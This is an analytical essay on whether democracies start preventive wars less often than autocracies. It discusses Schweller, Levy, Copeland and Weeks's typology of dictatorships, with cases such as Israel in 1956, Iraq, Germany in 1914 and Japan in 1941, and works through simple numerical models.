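In *Preventive War and Democratic Politics* (2008), his presidential address to the International Studies Association, Levy objected to treating preventive wars as a distinct class, an objection that bears directly on Schweller's survey. An elected leader with a preventive motive has good reason to wait for a provocation, as Bethmann did, or to arrange one. The resulting war will have several causes, so a scholar looking for unmistakable preventive wars will leave it out. Democracies could therefore act on preventive motives fairly often and still appear never to start preventive wars.

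The same standard for what counts as a preventive war has to apply to autocracies. If border raids and the closure of the Straits of Tiran mean that Israel's 1956 war was not preventive, then Austria's quarrel with Serbia should count against calling Germany's war in 1914 preventive. Schweller's claim is easiest to defend if scholars require a purely preventive motive from democracies but accept mixed motives from autocracies, and a comparison made that way can't show whether the two differ in how readily they start preventive wars.

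The American wars against Iraq show that looking for preventive motives is different from looking for preventive wars. In 1991 the United States led a coalition that drove Iraq out of Kuwait, which Iraq had invaded the year before. Few people would call that war preventive, since reversing an invasion is an ordinary reason to fight. Yet Levy points out that American leaders appealed to popular fear of an Iraqi nuclear weapon as one of their main arguments for fighting. Such a weapon would have threatened American allies more immediately than the United States. The war is therefore a poor counterexample to Schweller's claim as he defines it, but it is evidence against his view that voters recoil from preventive arguments.

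The 2003 invasion of Iraq is harder to classify, because people disagree about whether prevention was the motive or only the public justification. President George W. Bush said in January 2002 that Iraq and other hostile states posed a "grave and growing danger" because they were seeking weapons of mass destruction. This was a preventive argument, since it concerned what Iraq might later be able to do. If the administration believed it, the motive was preventive even though Iraq turned out to have no such weapons. If the real aim was to remove a hostile government or demonstrate American power after the attacks of September 11, 2001, the war was not preventive, but officials still chose a preventive argument because they expected it to persuade people, and Congress voted for the war. Either reading weakens the idea that democratic publics will not tolerate preventive war. However, *Deliberating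 Preventive War* quotes an observer who thought that calling the war "pre-emptive" gave it a legitimacy that "preventive" would not have. If so, the norm against preventive war still had some force, though not enough to stop the invasion. Even if the war was preventive, it does not contradict Schweller's argument, because his footnote about weak opponents allowed for such wars and Iraq was far weaker than the United States.

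### Why voters may go along

Levy quotes Bernard Brodie's view that Americans support bold action only out of "great anger or great fright," and that a rise in an enemy's capability is not frightening enough. Brodie was explaining restraint, but his view also suggests when restraint would fail. A government that wants a preventive war has to connect the rival's growing strength with something people already fear or resent. This was easy for Israel's government, because the population, as Golani describes it, consisted mostly of recent immigrants who lived in constant fear of another war. The Bush administration could draw on the memory of September 11, although Iraq had no apparent connection to it. Silverstone analyzed the congressional debate of October 2002 for the Carnegie Council and concluded that the United States had no general democratic norm against preventive war.

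Electoral accountability can even encourage preventive war. Levy notes strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely than authoritarian ones to lose office after a defeat. A leader who fears punishment for losing has a reason to fight while the odds are good, although scholars usually take this evidence as a reason for democracies to be cautious. In the worked example, add a penalty of 0.4 for losing any war, now or later. A war today carries a 40 percent risk of defeat, so the value of attacking falls from 0.5 to 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.34. A later war carries a 60 percent risk, so its value falls from 0.3 to 0.3 − 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.06. The rising state can then leave its opponent no more than 0.06 in later periods, which reduces the value of waiting to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.06 = 0.154. The advantage of attacking grows from 0.13 to about 0.19.

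The calculation assumes that the same leader, or one with the same fears, will face the later crisis. Levy noted that an elected leader who expects to have retired by then can leave the problem to a successor. The two effects work against each other, and which is stronger probably depends on how soon the decline will be felt. If the rival will be dangerous before the next election, accountability gives the leader little reason to wait.

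### Copeland's structural argument

A more radical challenge is that domestic politics matters little once a state expects to decline far enough. In *The Origins of Major War* (2000), Dale Copeland argues that major wars usually begin when a militarily dominant state expects a deep and lasting decline. He calls his argument "dynamic differentials theory" because it considers both the size of power gaps and how they are changing. According to the publisher's description, the causes Copeland identifies "transcend" styles of government.

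Copeland's theory also considers the number of great powers. When there are several, a state that attacks one rival may exhaust itself and become vulnerable to another, so it needs a considerable military advantage before it will start a major war. When there are only two, they have less to fear from other states. Levy adds that a declining state is more likely to find future allies when there are several great powers. This offers another explanation for the alliances that Schweller attributes to democracy, since having more potential allies helps any declining state, democratic or not.

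The worked example shows what the structural argument implies about k. The declining state attacks if

p1 − c − k > (1 − d) + d(p2 − c).

If p2 is at least 0.1 and everything except p2 and k keeps its earlier value, this reduces to k < 0.49 − 0.9 × p2. Each 0.1 drop in the state's later chance of winning raises the penalty needed to prevent war by 0.09.

| Later chance of winning (p2) | Value of waiting | Penalty (k) needed to prevent war |
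|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| 0.4 | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 | 0.19 | 0.31 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

Suppose that the penalty for an unprovoked attack is 0.05 for a dictator and 0.20 for an elected leader. Neither attacks if p2 is above about 0.49, and both attack if it is below about 0.32. The difference in penalties matters only between those values, where the dictator attacks and the elected leader waits. On this reading, Copeland can be right that deep decline overwhelms domestic constraints, and Schweller that those constraints prevent some wars when decline is moderate.

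The structural claim is stronger if k is much the same for every leader, or if it shrinks as the danger grows. It could plausibly shrink, because a frightened public is less likely to punish a leader for acting. But the claim also assumes that no political system imposes a severe penalty. In this example, a k above 0.40 would rule out a preventive attack however far the state expected to decline.

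Expecting a steep decline can also lead a state to start a war it will probably lose. Levy notes that weaker states rarely start preventive wars against stronger ones, and treats Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 as an important exception. Copeland attributes the attack to Japanese fears of economic and military decline, as trade restrictions threatened to cut off essential resources. A state with a 40 percent chance of winning now would value an attack at 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3. If it expected its chance to fall to 10 percent or less, waiting would be worth at most 0.1, so attacking would be the better choice despite the high risk.

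British policy in the 1930s helps the structural side because it offers a reason for a democracy's restraint that is unrelated to voters. Levy, summarizing his work with Norrin Ripsman, says that Britain expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, and he calls this the critical factor behind appeasement. A temporary decline gives a state much less reason to fight. If the declining state in the example expects to recover its original strength after one bad period, waiting is worth up to 0.1 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.505, slightly more than attacking, even if the rival takes everything during that period. Levy also reports Silverstone's view that British and French leaders in 1936 feared a preventive war would lack legitimacy at home, but thinks that argument needs more empirical work. The two explanations could both be true.

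Copeland's cases are weak evidence that expected decline matters more than regime type. In a review of the book, Wei Zongyou (2002) explains that Copeland wanted to account for major wars across history, so he concentrated on factors that operate at all times and set transient ones aside. That is a reasonable way to build a general theory, but it means that he left out most domestic politics from the start. His most important attackers, Germany in 1914 and in 1939, were autocracies. These cases can show that expected decline influenced when autocracies went to war, but to show that decline outweighs regime type, he would need democracies that faced an equally deep decline and attacked just as readily.

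### From "can" to "just as often"

Critics of Schweller sometimes move from the finding that democracies can start preventive wars to the claim that they do so as often as autocracies, or that regime type makes no difference. The evidence is much stronger for some of these conclusions than for others.

A single clear case would show that democracies can start preventive wars. Israel's 1956 war qualifies if the preventive motive only has to have been necessary for the war, but this is disputable if prevention has to have been the primary cause. Together with the two Iraq wars, it gives good reason to reject the claim that democracies never start preventive wars. Levy reaches roughly the same conclusion. He calls Schweller's claim too strong, but he finds it plausible that democracies are more constrained than other states and thinks researchers should test the idea.

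Estimating how often democracies or autocracies start preventive wars requires counting both the attacks and the occasions on which each kind of state could have attacked but did not. Israel's attack does not show how many declining democracies chose to wait. Britain accepted the rise of the United States, and the United States allowed both the Soviet Union and China to build nuclear weapons, but autocracies have let rivals rise too.

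Regime type could matter even if democracies and autocracies attacked at the same rate, because the two groups may face declines of different severity. For example, autocracies might attack in 10 percent of moderate declines and 40 percent of severe ones, and democracies in 5 and 20 percent. If all of the democracies' declines were severe but only a third of the autocracies' were, both groups would attack in 20 percent of cases, even though democracy halved the risk of war at each level of severity.

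To show that regime type is irrelevant, critics would have to find that leaders of different kinds of state respond alike to the same expected loss of power. None of the work on Sinai or Iraq tests this, and comparing democracies with all autocracies would not be enough. If half of all dictators faced the same penalty at home as an elected prime minister and the other half faced none, autocracies would on average look only somewhat less restrained than democracies. A researcher with few cases might see no difference and miss the dictators who face no penalty.

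## The case that personalist dictators are the least constrained

Autocrats differ greatly in what they risk at home by using force. Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues in the party leadership dismissed him in 1964, two years after he backed down over Soviet missiles in Cuba. Saddam Hussein stayed in power after leading Iraq into two disastrous wars. Political scientist Jessica Weeks built a theory on this difference in *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and the book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). Weeks argues that some autocrats answer to insiders who can punish them for their foreign policy, and that when those insiders are civilians, the leader is about as cautious as an elected one.

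Researchers had noticed part of this pattern before Weeks. *The Conflict Behavior of Authoritarian Regimes* (Peceny and Butler 2004) reports that earlier work with Barbara Geddes's data had found single-party regimes somewhat more peaceful than other autocracies, and personalist dictatorships more prone to conflict. Weeks offered an explanation and also distinguished civilian-run regimes from military-run ones.

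### Four kinds of autocracy

Weeks classifies an autocracy by whether insiders can remove the leader, and by whether the people who matter are civilians or officers.

| Type | Who can remove the leader | Leader's cost if a war goes badly | Attitude to force | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine | Civilian elite | High | Skeptical | Soviet Union under Khrushchev |
| Junta | Military officers | High | Favorable | Argentina in 1982 |
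| Boss | Nobody, reliably | Low | Depends on the leader | Iraq under Saddam Hussein |
| Strongman | Nobody, reliably | Low | Favorable | Egypt under Nasser |

In Weeks's theory, leaders and insiders weigh the chance of winning, the losses from fighting, the consequences of defeat, and how much more victory would bring than further diplomacy. The civilian insiders in a "machine", a nonpersonalist civilian autocracy, gain no more from a war than voters do and fear defeat as much. A leader who wants to keep their support should therefore start only conflicts that look likely to succeed.

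Officers can also dismiss a leader who loses, but Weeks expects them to approve of force more readily. The armed forces benefit from war and arms buildups, and officers tend to be pessimistic about diplomacy. They also pay close attention to the operational advantages of striking first, which could make a preventive attack look more attractive to them than to civilians.

A boss or a strongman can leave most of the burden of fighting to other people while keeping the glory and some of the spoils. He will also probably stay in power after a defeat. A strongman comes from the military, so he has an officer's outlook as well. Weeks therefore expects strongmen to start the most conflicts, followed by bosses, juntas and machines.

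### What the data show

Weeks's main statistical test covers roughly 1945 to 2000. Each observation is an ordered pair of states in one year, so India toward Pakistan in 1970 is one observation and Pakistan toward India is another. Weeks tested whether the way the first state was governed was related to whether it started a militarized dispute with the second. The models control for characteristics of the pair, such as distance, and include fixed effects, which remove the influence of lasting differences that the other variables miss.

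Bosses and strongmen started disputes significantly more often than machines and democracies did, and Weeks found no difference between machines and democracies. Juntas also started more disputes than machines or democracies. In a second set of tests, which goes back to the years between the world wars, machines won conflicts as often as democracies did. Bosses and strongmen were significantly more likely to lose, yet far more likely to stay in office after losing. These results fit together, since a leader who expects to survive defeat can risk fighting at worse odds.

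*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 7* (Reiter, Downes and colleagues, 2016) examined Weeks's book, and Weeks replied to the contributors. One of them, Alex Weisiger, found the results for juntas the least convincing. Juntas fought only eight wars in the data and lost three. Japan fought four of the eight, and Weeks counts three of those four as draws. Weisiger considers it reasonable to count Japan's war with China and its 1939 border war with the Soviet Union at Nomonhan as defeats. Juntas would then have lost five of eight wars and would look much like personalist dictatorships.

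The typology also leaves out many governments. The four types account for 2,053 country-years in Weeks's data, while new or unstable regimes and other stable autocracies account for 2,921. These stable autocracies include the Gulf monarchies and Iran after 1979. Weisiger thinks many of them could count as machines, because a royal family or a body of clerics can punish the leader. If they behaved differently from the machines in the data, the finding that machines resemble democracies might not hold once they were included. Weeks agreed that researchers should check this with newer data.

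Communist states account for 387 of the 627 machine-years, or 62 percent. Their leaders may have avoided risky wars because they believed history was on their side, not because they feared their colleagues. If so, communist machines should account for most of the caution, but a preliminary analysis by Weisiger found that it came mainly from noncommunist machines, such as Mexico under its long-ruling party. That finding supports Weeks's general theory but makes the result less certain for communist party-states. Reiter's inference about China, which Weeks generally counts as a machine after 1976, therefore needs caution even if Xi Jinping is still accountable to others.

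Hein Goemans objected that a regime may keep the same form for decades, so counting it again every year, against every possible target, can make a result look more certain than it is. Weeks replied that the best predictors of conflict, including trade and shared interests, are features of pairs of states, so a simpler dataset would have left out important causes. Both points seem right. The direction of the results is plausible, but they are based on far fewer separate regimes than observations.

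### Saddam Hussein

Saddam became president of Iraq in July 1979 and immediately purged the ruling Baath Party, executing several of its senior members. After that, no group in the party or the army could reliably stop him. He attacked Iran in September 1980.

The Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Saddam Hussein* (2007) describes Saddam's attack on Iran as opportunistic and misjudged. The revolution that overthrew the Shah had left Iran in disorder, and Saddam hoped to seize the oil province of Khuzestan and make Iraq the leading power on both sides of the Gulf. Instead, the Iranian army and middle class rallied to the new government, and Iraq was soon fighting a larger enemy on its own territory. The war lasted eight years and left Iraq heavily in debt.

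Weeks uses Saddam's 1990 invasion of Kuwait as a main case in the book, and argues that a leader with more reason to fear punishment, and less megalomania, would not have taken such a gamble. After losing the war, Saddam put down uprisings at home and ruled until the United States invaded in 2003.

The case fits the prediction that a boss will gamble, lose and survive. It is harder to tell whether Saddam gambled because he was unconstrained or whether another man in the same position would have been more careful. Goemans argues that case studies need to ask how a machine, a junta and a democracy would each have acted in the same situation. For Iraq, that would mean imagining a Baath leadership that could outvote Saddam. His colleagues might have refused to invade Kuwait, but they might also have shared his anger over Iraq's debts and Kuwait's oil policy.

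Neither of Saddam's wars, against Iran or Kuwait, is a clear example of prevention. Iran had about three times Iraq's population and was likely to recover from the revolution, so Saddam had reason to think that his advantage would not last. But an opportunist would also have attacked at such a moment. If Iran's weakness had been permanent, an opportunist would still have wanted Khuzestan, while a leader who only feared a stronger Iran would have had no reason to fight. Saddam's ambitions in the Gulf suggest opportunism, although he also had grounds to fear a revolutionary government that appealed to Iraq's Shiite majority. Kuwait was not overtaking Iraq militarily. Both wars are good evidence that Saddam was willing to take risks, but little evidence of how he would have responded to decline alone.

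### The size of the winning coalition

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues explain the effect of regime type differently in *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). Their theory is about the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in office. A leader can reward them with private favors, such as money and posts, or with policies that benefit everyone. Favors are effective when the coalition is small.

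Suppose a dictator divides 100 units among 50 generals and party bosses, so each gets 2. An elected leader who needs ten million votes can give each supporter almost nothing and has to rely on successful policies. If a lost war takes 1 unit from every citizen, the dictator's supporters are still ahead by 1 and may lose their places if somebody else takes over, while the voters are behind by about 1 and have little to lose by choosing a new leader.

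Defeat therefore threatens elected leaders more. On this theory, they will tend to avoid wars they might lose and put more resources into the wars they fight. A declining democracy might well start a preventive war against a rising opponent that it could still beat easily, but it would be unlikely to copy Japan's desperate attack of 1941. Regime type would then affect which preventive wars a state starts at least as much as how many it starts.

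Weeks's findings fit the theory poorly. A politburo and a dictator's inner circle are both small, so if only coalition size mattered, the leader of a machine should be nearly as careless about war as a boss. Yet Weeks found machines to be as cautious as democracies. The important difference may be whether coalition members can act together. A politburo that meets regularly and controls appointments can agree to dismiss a leader. Saddam's associates depended on him for their posts and their lives, and any who proposed removing him risked being denounced by the others. If this is right, coalition size is a poor guide to the domestic penalty for starting a war.

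### Political bias

In *Political Bias and War* (2007), the economists Jackson and Morelli define a leader's political bias, B, as his share of the gains from war divided by his share of what the country puts at risk. A ruler who controls 5 percent of his country's wealth but would take 10 percent of the spoils has a bias of 2. A leader whose incentives match the country's has a bias of 1, and one who would lose office after a defeat may have a bias below 1.

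In their model, war destroys a fraction C of each country's wealth, and the winner takes a fraction G of the loser's. If p is the chance of winning, a leader wants to attack when

B × p × G × (rival's wealth) > [C + (1 − p) × G] × (own wealth).

If two countries each have a wealth of 100 and an even chance of winning, with C = 0.1 and G = 0.4, the expected gain from attacking is 0.5 × 0.4 × 100 = 20, and the expected loss is (0.1 + 0.5 × 0.4) × 100 = 30. An unbiased leader stays at peace, while a leader with a bias above 1.5 attacks. If only the chance of winning, p, varies, a leader with bias B attacks when p > 1.25 ÷ (B + 1).

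| Political bias (B) | Chance of winning above which the leader attacks |
|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5% |
| 1.5 | 50% |
| 2 | about 42% |
| 3 | about 31% |

A strongly biased leader will start wars he thinks he will probably lose. If dictators tend to be more biased than elected leaders, this helps explain why democracies usually win their wars against autocracies, and why bosses and strongmen lose so often, as Weeks found.

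Countries can also pay to avoid war. In the example, an unbiased leader would give up as much as 10, his country's expected loss from fighting. A payment of 5 is enough to satisfy a rival with a bias of 2, and 10 is just enough for a rival with a bias of 3. If the rival's bias is greater than 3, no payment the first country would make can prevent the war. Two unbiased leaders can always find a payment that both prefer to fighting, provided that the recipient can commit to peace afterward. Jackson and Morelli call this result "unbiased peace" and suggest it as an explanation of the democratic peace.

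Jackson and Morelli show that without that commitment, even two unbiased leaders may fight a preventive war, depending on how much a shift in wealth changes the odds of winning. A leader can therefore start one without any personal stake in it, though a biased leader is willing to do so over a smaller decline.

The earlier worked example shows how personal gains from victory can lead a ruler to attack when an unbiased leader would wait. Suppose the declining state's chance of winning falls only from 0.6 to 0.55. For an unbiased leader, attacking is worth 0.5 and waiting is worth up to 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.45 = 0.505, so he waits. If personal benefits make victory worth 1.5 times as much to the ruler, attacking is worth 1.5 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.8. A later war would be worth 1.5 × 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.725, so waiting is worth about 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.725 = 0.75, and he attacks.

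Elected leaders may be biased too. Jackson and Morelli mention presidents who expect a war to help them win reelection or who have ties to companies that would profit from it. Citizens may even prefer a biased leader, because in the example a leader with a bias of 3 can extract a payment of 10 from an unbiased neighbor without fighting. If voters choose such a leader before they know how much their country could gain from a war, they sometimes get a war instead. The model therefore supports Weeks only if personalist rulers really do gain more from war, or risk less, than other leaders. Researchers cannot observe bias directly, and inferring it from a leader's wars would make the explanation circular.

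### When losing office means prison or death

A dictator may be less likely than an elected leader to lose office after a defeat but have much more to lose. Inkstick's *Civil Workshopping Part II* quotes research which found that personalist rulers who lose power are more likely than other rulers to lose it violently. Suppose an elected leader has a 50 percent chance of losing office after a defeat, with a personal harm of 1. A dictator has only a 10 percent chance, but overthrow would mean death, with a harm of 10. The expected harm is 0.5 for the elected leader and 1 for the dictator, so the dictator is constrained too.

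Weeks answers that the leaders of the most belligerent regimes are rarely punished. This meets the objection if dictators judge their own risk by how often others have been punished, but a ruler who has killed his predecessors may think his risk is higher.

Fear of punishment can also make a leader more willing to fight. Debs and Goemans, in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War* (2010), argue that leaders make concessions more readily when the outcome matters little to their hold on office and when losing office would not hurt them much. An elected leader can retire safely after a humiliating settlement, but a dictator may prefer to fight if he thinks the same settlement would embolden his enemies at home. This would explain much of the pattern Weeks found, though Weeks's theory gives nearly the opposite reason, that personalist dictators fight because they feel safe.

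The two accounts also disagree about which leaders' tenure depends more on the result of a war. Debs and Goemans hold that the result affects an elected leader's tenure relatively little compared with a dictator's. But Weeks found that personalist dictators usually survive defeat, and Levy cites strong evidence that democratic leaders are more likely to fall.

A leader already in danger may even start a war that he expects to lose. Suppose he has a 30 percent chance of surviving if he does nothing, and would survive a war only if he won it. A war with a 40 percent chance of victory then gives him better odds than peace, and defeat would be little worse for him than what his rivals were about to do anyway.

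Goemans thinks that this kind of reasoning contributed to Argentina's invasion of the Falkland Islands in 1982. About 38 percent of the South American leaders who lost office between 1945 and 1982 lost it irregularly, for instance in a coup, and 76 percent of those suffered exile, prison or death. Only about 10 percent of those who left office regularly were punished. General Leopoldo Galtieri, who led the junta, had taken power with the support of Admiral Jorge Anaya, who wanted the islands. Goemans argues that Galtieri feared what Anaya would do if he delayed.

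Weeks agrees that Galtieri worried about Anaya but doesn't think the invasion was a desperate gamble. Junta members had favored taking the islands before they came to power, and Weeks found that earlier Argentine juntas had seldom punished the leaders they deposed. Galtieri did go to prison for having invaded, but only after democracy returned. Weisiger adds that the junta had reason to be optimistic, because Britain had privately said it would give up the islands if the inhabitants agreed, and retaking them would require a landing thousands of miles from home. Weeks seems to have the better argument on this case. But both accounts describe a leader whose colleagues wanted him to attack, so in the worked example's terms, the domestic penalty was probably negative, even though powerful insiders could remove him.

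### Dictators who cannot control their armies

Alexander Downes thinks Weeks overlooked an important kind of regime, in which a civilian governs but officers can overthrow him. The army may remove such a leader for refusing to fight, or start a war without asking him. Downes cites a count in which military actors overthrew 260 of the 501 leaders who lost power irregularly and whose manner of exit is known.

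Imperial Japan is one of his examples. Its constitution allowed the army or navy to topple a cabinet by withdrawing its minister, and in 1931 its army in Manchuria ignored orders from Tokyo and started a war there. Another is Germany before 1914, where civilians had no say in military planning and diplomats had to adapt to a war plan that involved invading Belgium.

Weeks replied that the term "junta" covers these cases because it refers to who can remove the leader, not who holds the office. Japan therefore counts as a junta by 1937, despite its civilian prime minister, and imperial Germany might also count as one. This preserves the typology, but it also means that two of the most frequently cited preventive attackers, Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941, were not personalist dictatorships. Officers in both countries could punish civilian leaders, and their influence generally favored war.

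Personalist dictators also fear their armies, and many try to make coups harder, which scholars call coup-proofing. They replace competent officers with loyal ones, create rival forces, stop neighboring units from communicating and limit realistic training. These measures make the army fight badly. If the weakness is permanent, it discourages a dictator from attacking only slightly, because it also lowers the chance of winning a later war. Suppose that in the original example coup-proofing reduces the chance of winning by 0.1 both now and later. Attacking is then worth 0.4 and waiting 0.28, so the advantage of attacking falls only from 0.13 to 0.12. That advantage also barely changed when every war became more expensive.

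### Bad advice and the estimate of decline

A dictator who punishes people for bringing bad news will hear less of it. Goemans notes that if flatterers surround a personalist ruler, information that contradicts his beliefs may never reach him. Foreign governments may also struggle to learn what such a ruler wants, because so few people know. Weeks expects personalist leaders to misjudge their chances of winning, too.

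Flattery's effect on preventive war depends on what the flatterers exaggerate. If they persuade the ruler that his army has a 0.7 chance of winning today instead of 0.6, but leave his expectation for later at 0.4, the advantage of attacking rises from 0.13 to 0.23. If they also exaggerate his later chance by the same amount, the advantage rises only to 0.14. If they tell him that his country is not declining, he loses the motive for preventive war. Frightened advisers can therefore make a ruler complacent as well as aggressive.

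Subordinates who agree with the ruler are most dangerous when he already believes that a rival is about to overtake him. An unbiased leader would not attack over the mild decline from 0.6 to 0.55. But a ruler who thinks his chance will fall to 0.45 will value waiting at only 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.415 and attack. A boss's intelligence chief has good reason to agree with that forecast, whereas a skeptical colleague in a machine might question it. Weeks's study of North Vietnam, for example, found that its leaders consulted one another extensively during the Vietnam War.

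Divided control of the army can also distort information. Weeks counts Egypt's President Nasser as a strongman in 1967, but Downes cites research showing that Nasser was competing for power with his military chief, Abdel Hakim Amer. Amer sent troops into Sinai without consulting Nasser, and the intelligence services Amer controlled spent so much effort spying on Nasser and his allies that they knew little about the Israeli army. Nasser would have had trouble estimating Egypt's strength accurately, whatever his intentions.

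### Revolutionary leaders

Dictators' personalities may explain part of Weeks's result. Revolutions tend to bring aggressive leaders to power. *Revolution, Personalist Dictatorships, and International Conflict* (Colgan and Weeks 2015) argues that revolutions also promote conflict by changing a country's political institutions, often in ways that let one person rule without constraint. A simple comparison between personalist dictators and other autocrats may therefore overstate the effect of lacking constraints, because it also picks up the effect of personality.

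The two causes are hard to separate because each can reinforce the other. A ruthless leader is more likely to destroy the institutions that could restrain him, and a personalist system frees him to act on his ambitions. Regimes that began in revolution but kept a collective leadership, such as North Vietnam, offer a useful comparison. Collective leadership did not stop North Vietnam from fighting a great deal, though Weeks thinks that consultation helped it choose better strategies.

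### From disputes to preventive wars

Most of this research measures militarized disputes, which are the wrong measure for a theory of preventive war. A dispute can be a threat, a show of force or an invasion, and the state that starts one may have reasons unrelated to decline. Suppose that in a thousand comparable situations bosses start 20 disputes and machines start 10, but each group starts only 2 because it expects to grow weaker. Bosses would then be twice as likely to start disputes overall, but no more likely to start them preventively. Goemans makes the related point that one state can start a dispute but a war requires another to fight back, so a theory of who starts disputes does not by itself explain who ends up at war.

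It also matters what insiders punish a leader for. Weeks emphasizes that machines and juntas hold leaders responsible for losing. But the prospect of punishment for losing any war can give a leader, elected or not, a reason to attack preventively, which a boss who expects to survive defeat would not have. For machines to be more restrained than bosses about preventive war, their insiders must also object to unprovoked attacks. Weeks's claim that civilian elites are skeptical of force suggests that many would, but the dispute data do not separate penalties for losing from penalties for attacking without provocation.

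A dictator's security in office could also make preventive war more or less likely. One who expects to rule for life cannot leave the consequences of decline to a successor. But a dictator who thinks he has a 25 percent chance of being overthrown in each period, whatever he does, will care less about the future. In the worked example, this lowers the discount factor from 0.9 to 0.675, and waiting is the better choice below about 0.71. The personalist ruler most likely to start a preventive war is therefore one who feels secure at home and threatened from abroad, or one who believes the war would save him.

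Goemans also asks why a regime that stayed at peace in 1933 would go to war in 1938 if its form of government had not changed. Expected decline can explain the shift to war, with regime type affecting how much decline a leader will tolerate before attacking. Testing that idea would require evidence of what leaders expected each year.

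## What the historical record can and cannot show

Much of the debate relies on counting wars, because researchers seldom know what leaders expected in a given year. Careful scholars arrive at different counts because they disagree about what qualifies as a preventive war. Silverstone wrote in February 2003 that an invasion of Iraq would be the first preventive war any democracy had fought, although Levy and Gochal had already argued that Israel fought one in 1956.

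### Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941

A loose definition might include any war that probably would not have happened without the attacker's fear of losing relative power. A strict one, like Levy's, requires that this fear was the primary cause. Germany in 1914 and Japan in 1941 are among the best-known examples of preventive war, but both clearly qualify only under the loose definition.

German leaders expected Russia's army and railways to improve so much within a few years that Germany could no longer win a war on two fronts. Without that expectation they would probably have handled the crisis over Serbia more cautiously, so the war meets the loose definition. It meets the strict one if they used the crisis in July 1914 as an occasion to fight Russia, because prevention was then the primary cause. If they mainly wanted to rescue their Austrian ally and hoped that Russia would back down,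 fear of Russia only made them more willing to take a gamble that failed. A researcher who also requires an unprovoked attack would have to exclude the war, because Russia mobilized first, as German leaders had intended.

In 1941, Japan's leaders had reason to expect their position to weaken, because the American oil embargo was draining the navy's reserves and the United States was building a much larger fleet. Japan's attack therefore meets the loose definition of preventive war. But Japan had been fighting in China since 1937, and the United States had imposed the embargo in response to Japanese expansion. Japan arguably went to war for an empire in Asia, and expected decline determined only the date. Some scholars also limit the term to wars that the stronger side starts while it is still ahead, which would exclude Japan.

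Two of the most important autocratic cases become doubtful under the strict definition. The loose one includes both, but it also includes Israel's attack in 1956 and probably the invasion of Iraq. To get a list that includes Germany and Japan but no democracies, a researcher has to add another condition to either definition, such as Schweller's requirement that the opponent be a serious rival. That condition is defensible, but it then accounts for much of the pattern that the theory attributes to regime type.

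A better method would be to estimate how much the preventive motive contributed to each war and check whether it contributed more when autocrats made the decision. That would require historians to agree on the estimates, and after more than a century they still disagree about how much the motive contributed to the outbreak of war in 1914.

### Too few opportunities

Even a perfect definition would leave few cases. The bargaining theory of preventive war predicts fighting when a shift in power is large and fast, and *An Economic Theory of War* (Monteiro and Debs 2018) describes economic shifts of that kind as exceedingly rare. Few great powers were democracies before 1945, too. The usual examples of a democracy facing a rising power are about five pairs of states: Britain with the United States and with Germany around 1900, Britain and France each with Germany in the 1930s, and the United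 States with the Soviet Union after 1945.

If declining autocracies attacked 30 percent of the time and democracies were just as ready to attack, the chance of seeing no democratic attack in five opportunities would still be 0.7 to the fifth power, or about 17 percent. That chance would fall below 5 percent only after nine opportunities. If democracies attacked 10 percent of the time, a researcher would need 29 opportunities before the chance of seeing no attack fell below 5 percent. Five peaceful cases therefore cannot show whether democracies never start preventive wars or only rarely do, and they are only weak evidence that democracies differ from autocracies at all.

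The calculation also wrongly treats the five cases as independent. Britain appears in three of them, and France was reluctant to move against Germany without British support. There were many more democracies after 1945, but nuclear weapons have since given every kind of government a strong reason not to attack a great power.

### Wars that nobody fought

It is hard to count the times declining states held back from attacking, because governments don't declare restraint as they declare wars. A researcher can count the American nuclear monopoly as one refusal to attack or, by treating each year as a separate decision, as several. This choice can make a democracy's apparent rate of attack several times higher or lower.

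One solution is to count only cases in which officials seriously discussed an attack. That count depends on archives, and democracies usually open theirs sooner. Historians know a great deal about President Kennedy's interest in destroying China's nuclear program in the early 1960s. They know about a Soviet plan to attack a South African nuclear plant in the 1970s partly because Moscow asked Washington for help. Autocracies have probably considered and dropped other attacks that left no public record, and leaving those cases out would make autocracies look less restrained than they were.

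A deeper problem is that a list of preventive wars omits cases in which the threat of war deterred a rising state from arming. In Debs and Monteiro's *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, a state decides whether to invest in greater military power, knowing that its adversary may attack to stop it. If the adversary can see the investment clearly and would respond with war, the state does not invest, so there is no power shift and no preventive war to record.

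Deterrence could distort a comparison of regimes. Suppose everyone knows that a certain dictator will attack any neighbor that tries to build a nuclear weapon, so his neighbors do not try. He will have started no preventive wars. A democracy's neighbors may expect it to hold back, so more of them will try, and the democracy will have more opportunities to attack. If it attacks even a few of them, it will have started more preventive wars than the dictator, even though he was more willing to fight.

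In the same model, war happens when arming is hard to detect. A state may arm in secret to present its rival with a finished weapon, and the rival, knowing this, may attack on incomplete evidence. Debs and Monteiro conclude that the more effective preventive wars are, the more likely they are to hit states that are not arming, as the invasion of Iraq did. A government's record may therefore depend as much on how well it judges uncertain intelligence as on how willing it is to attack, and a count of wars cannot separate the two.

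### Britain and France in the 1930s

Britain and France did not attack Germany while it was rearming. One of the two main explanations, which is close to Schweller's theory, is that the public would not have tolerated an attack. Voters remembered the First World War, many in Britain thought the Treaty of Versailles had treated Germany unfairly, and a war to enforce the treaty would have looked illegitimate.

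Ripsman and Levy (2008), in *Wishful Thinking or Buying Time?*, argue instead that British leaders used appeasement to postpone war until Britain was better prepared. In their account, these leaders understood the Nazi threat and did not expect concessions to prevent an eventual war. By the Rhineland crisis in 1936, they believed that the military balance had already moved in Germany's favor, but that British rearmament would reverse it by the end of the decade.

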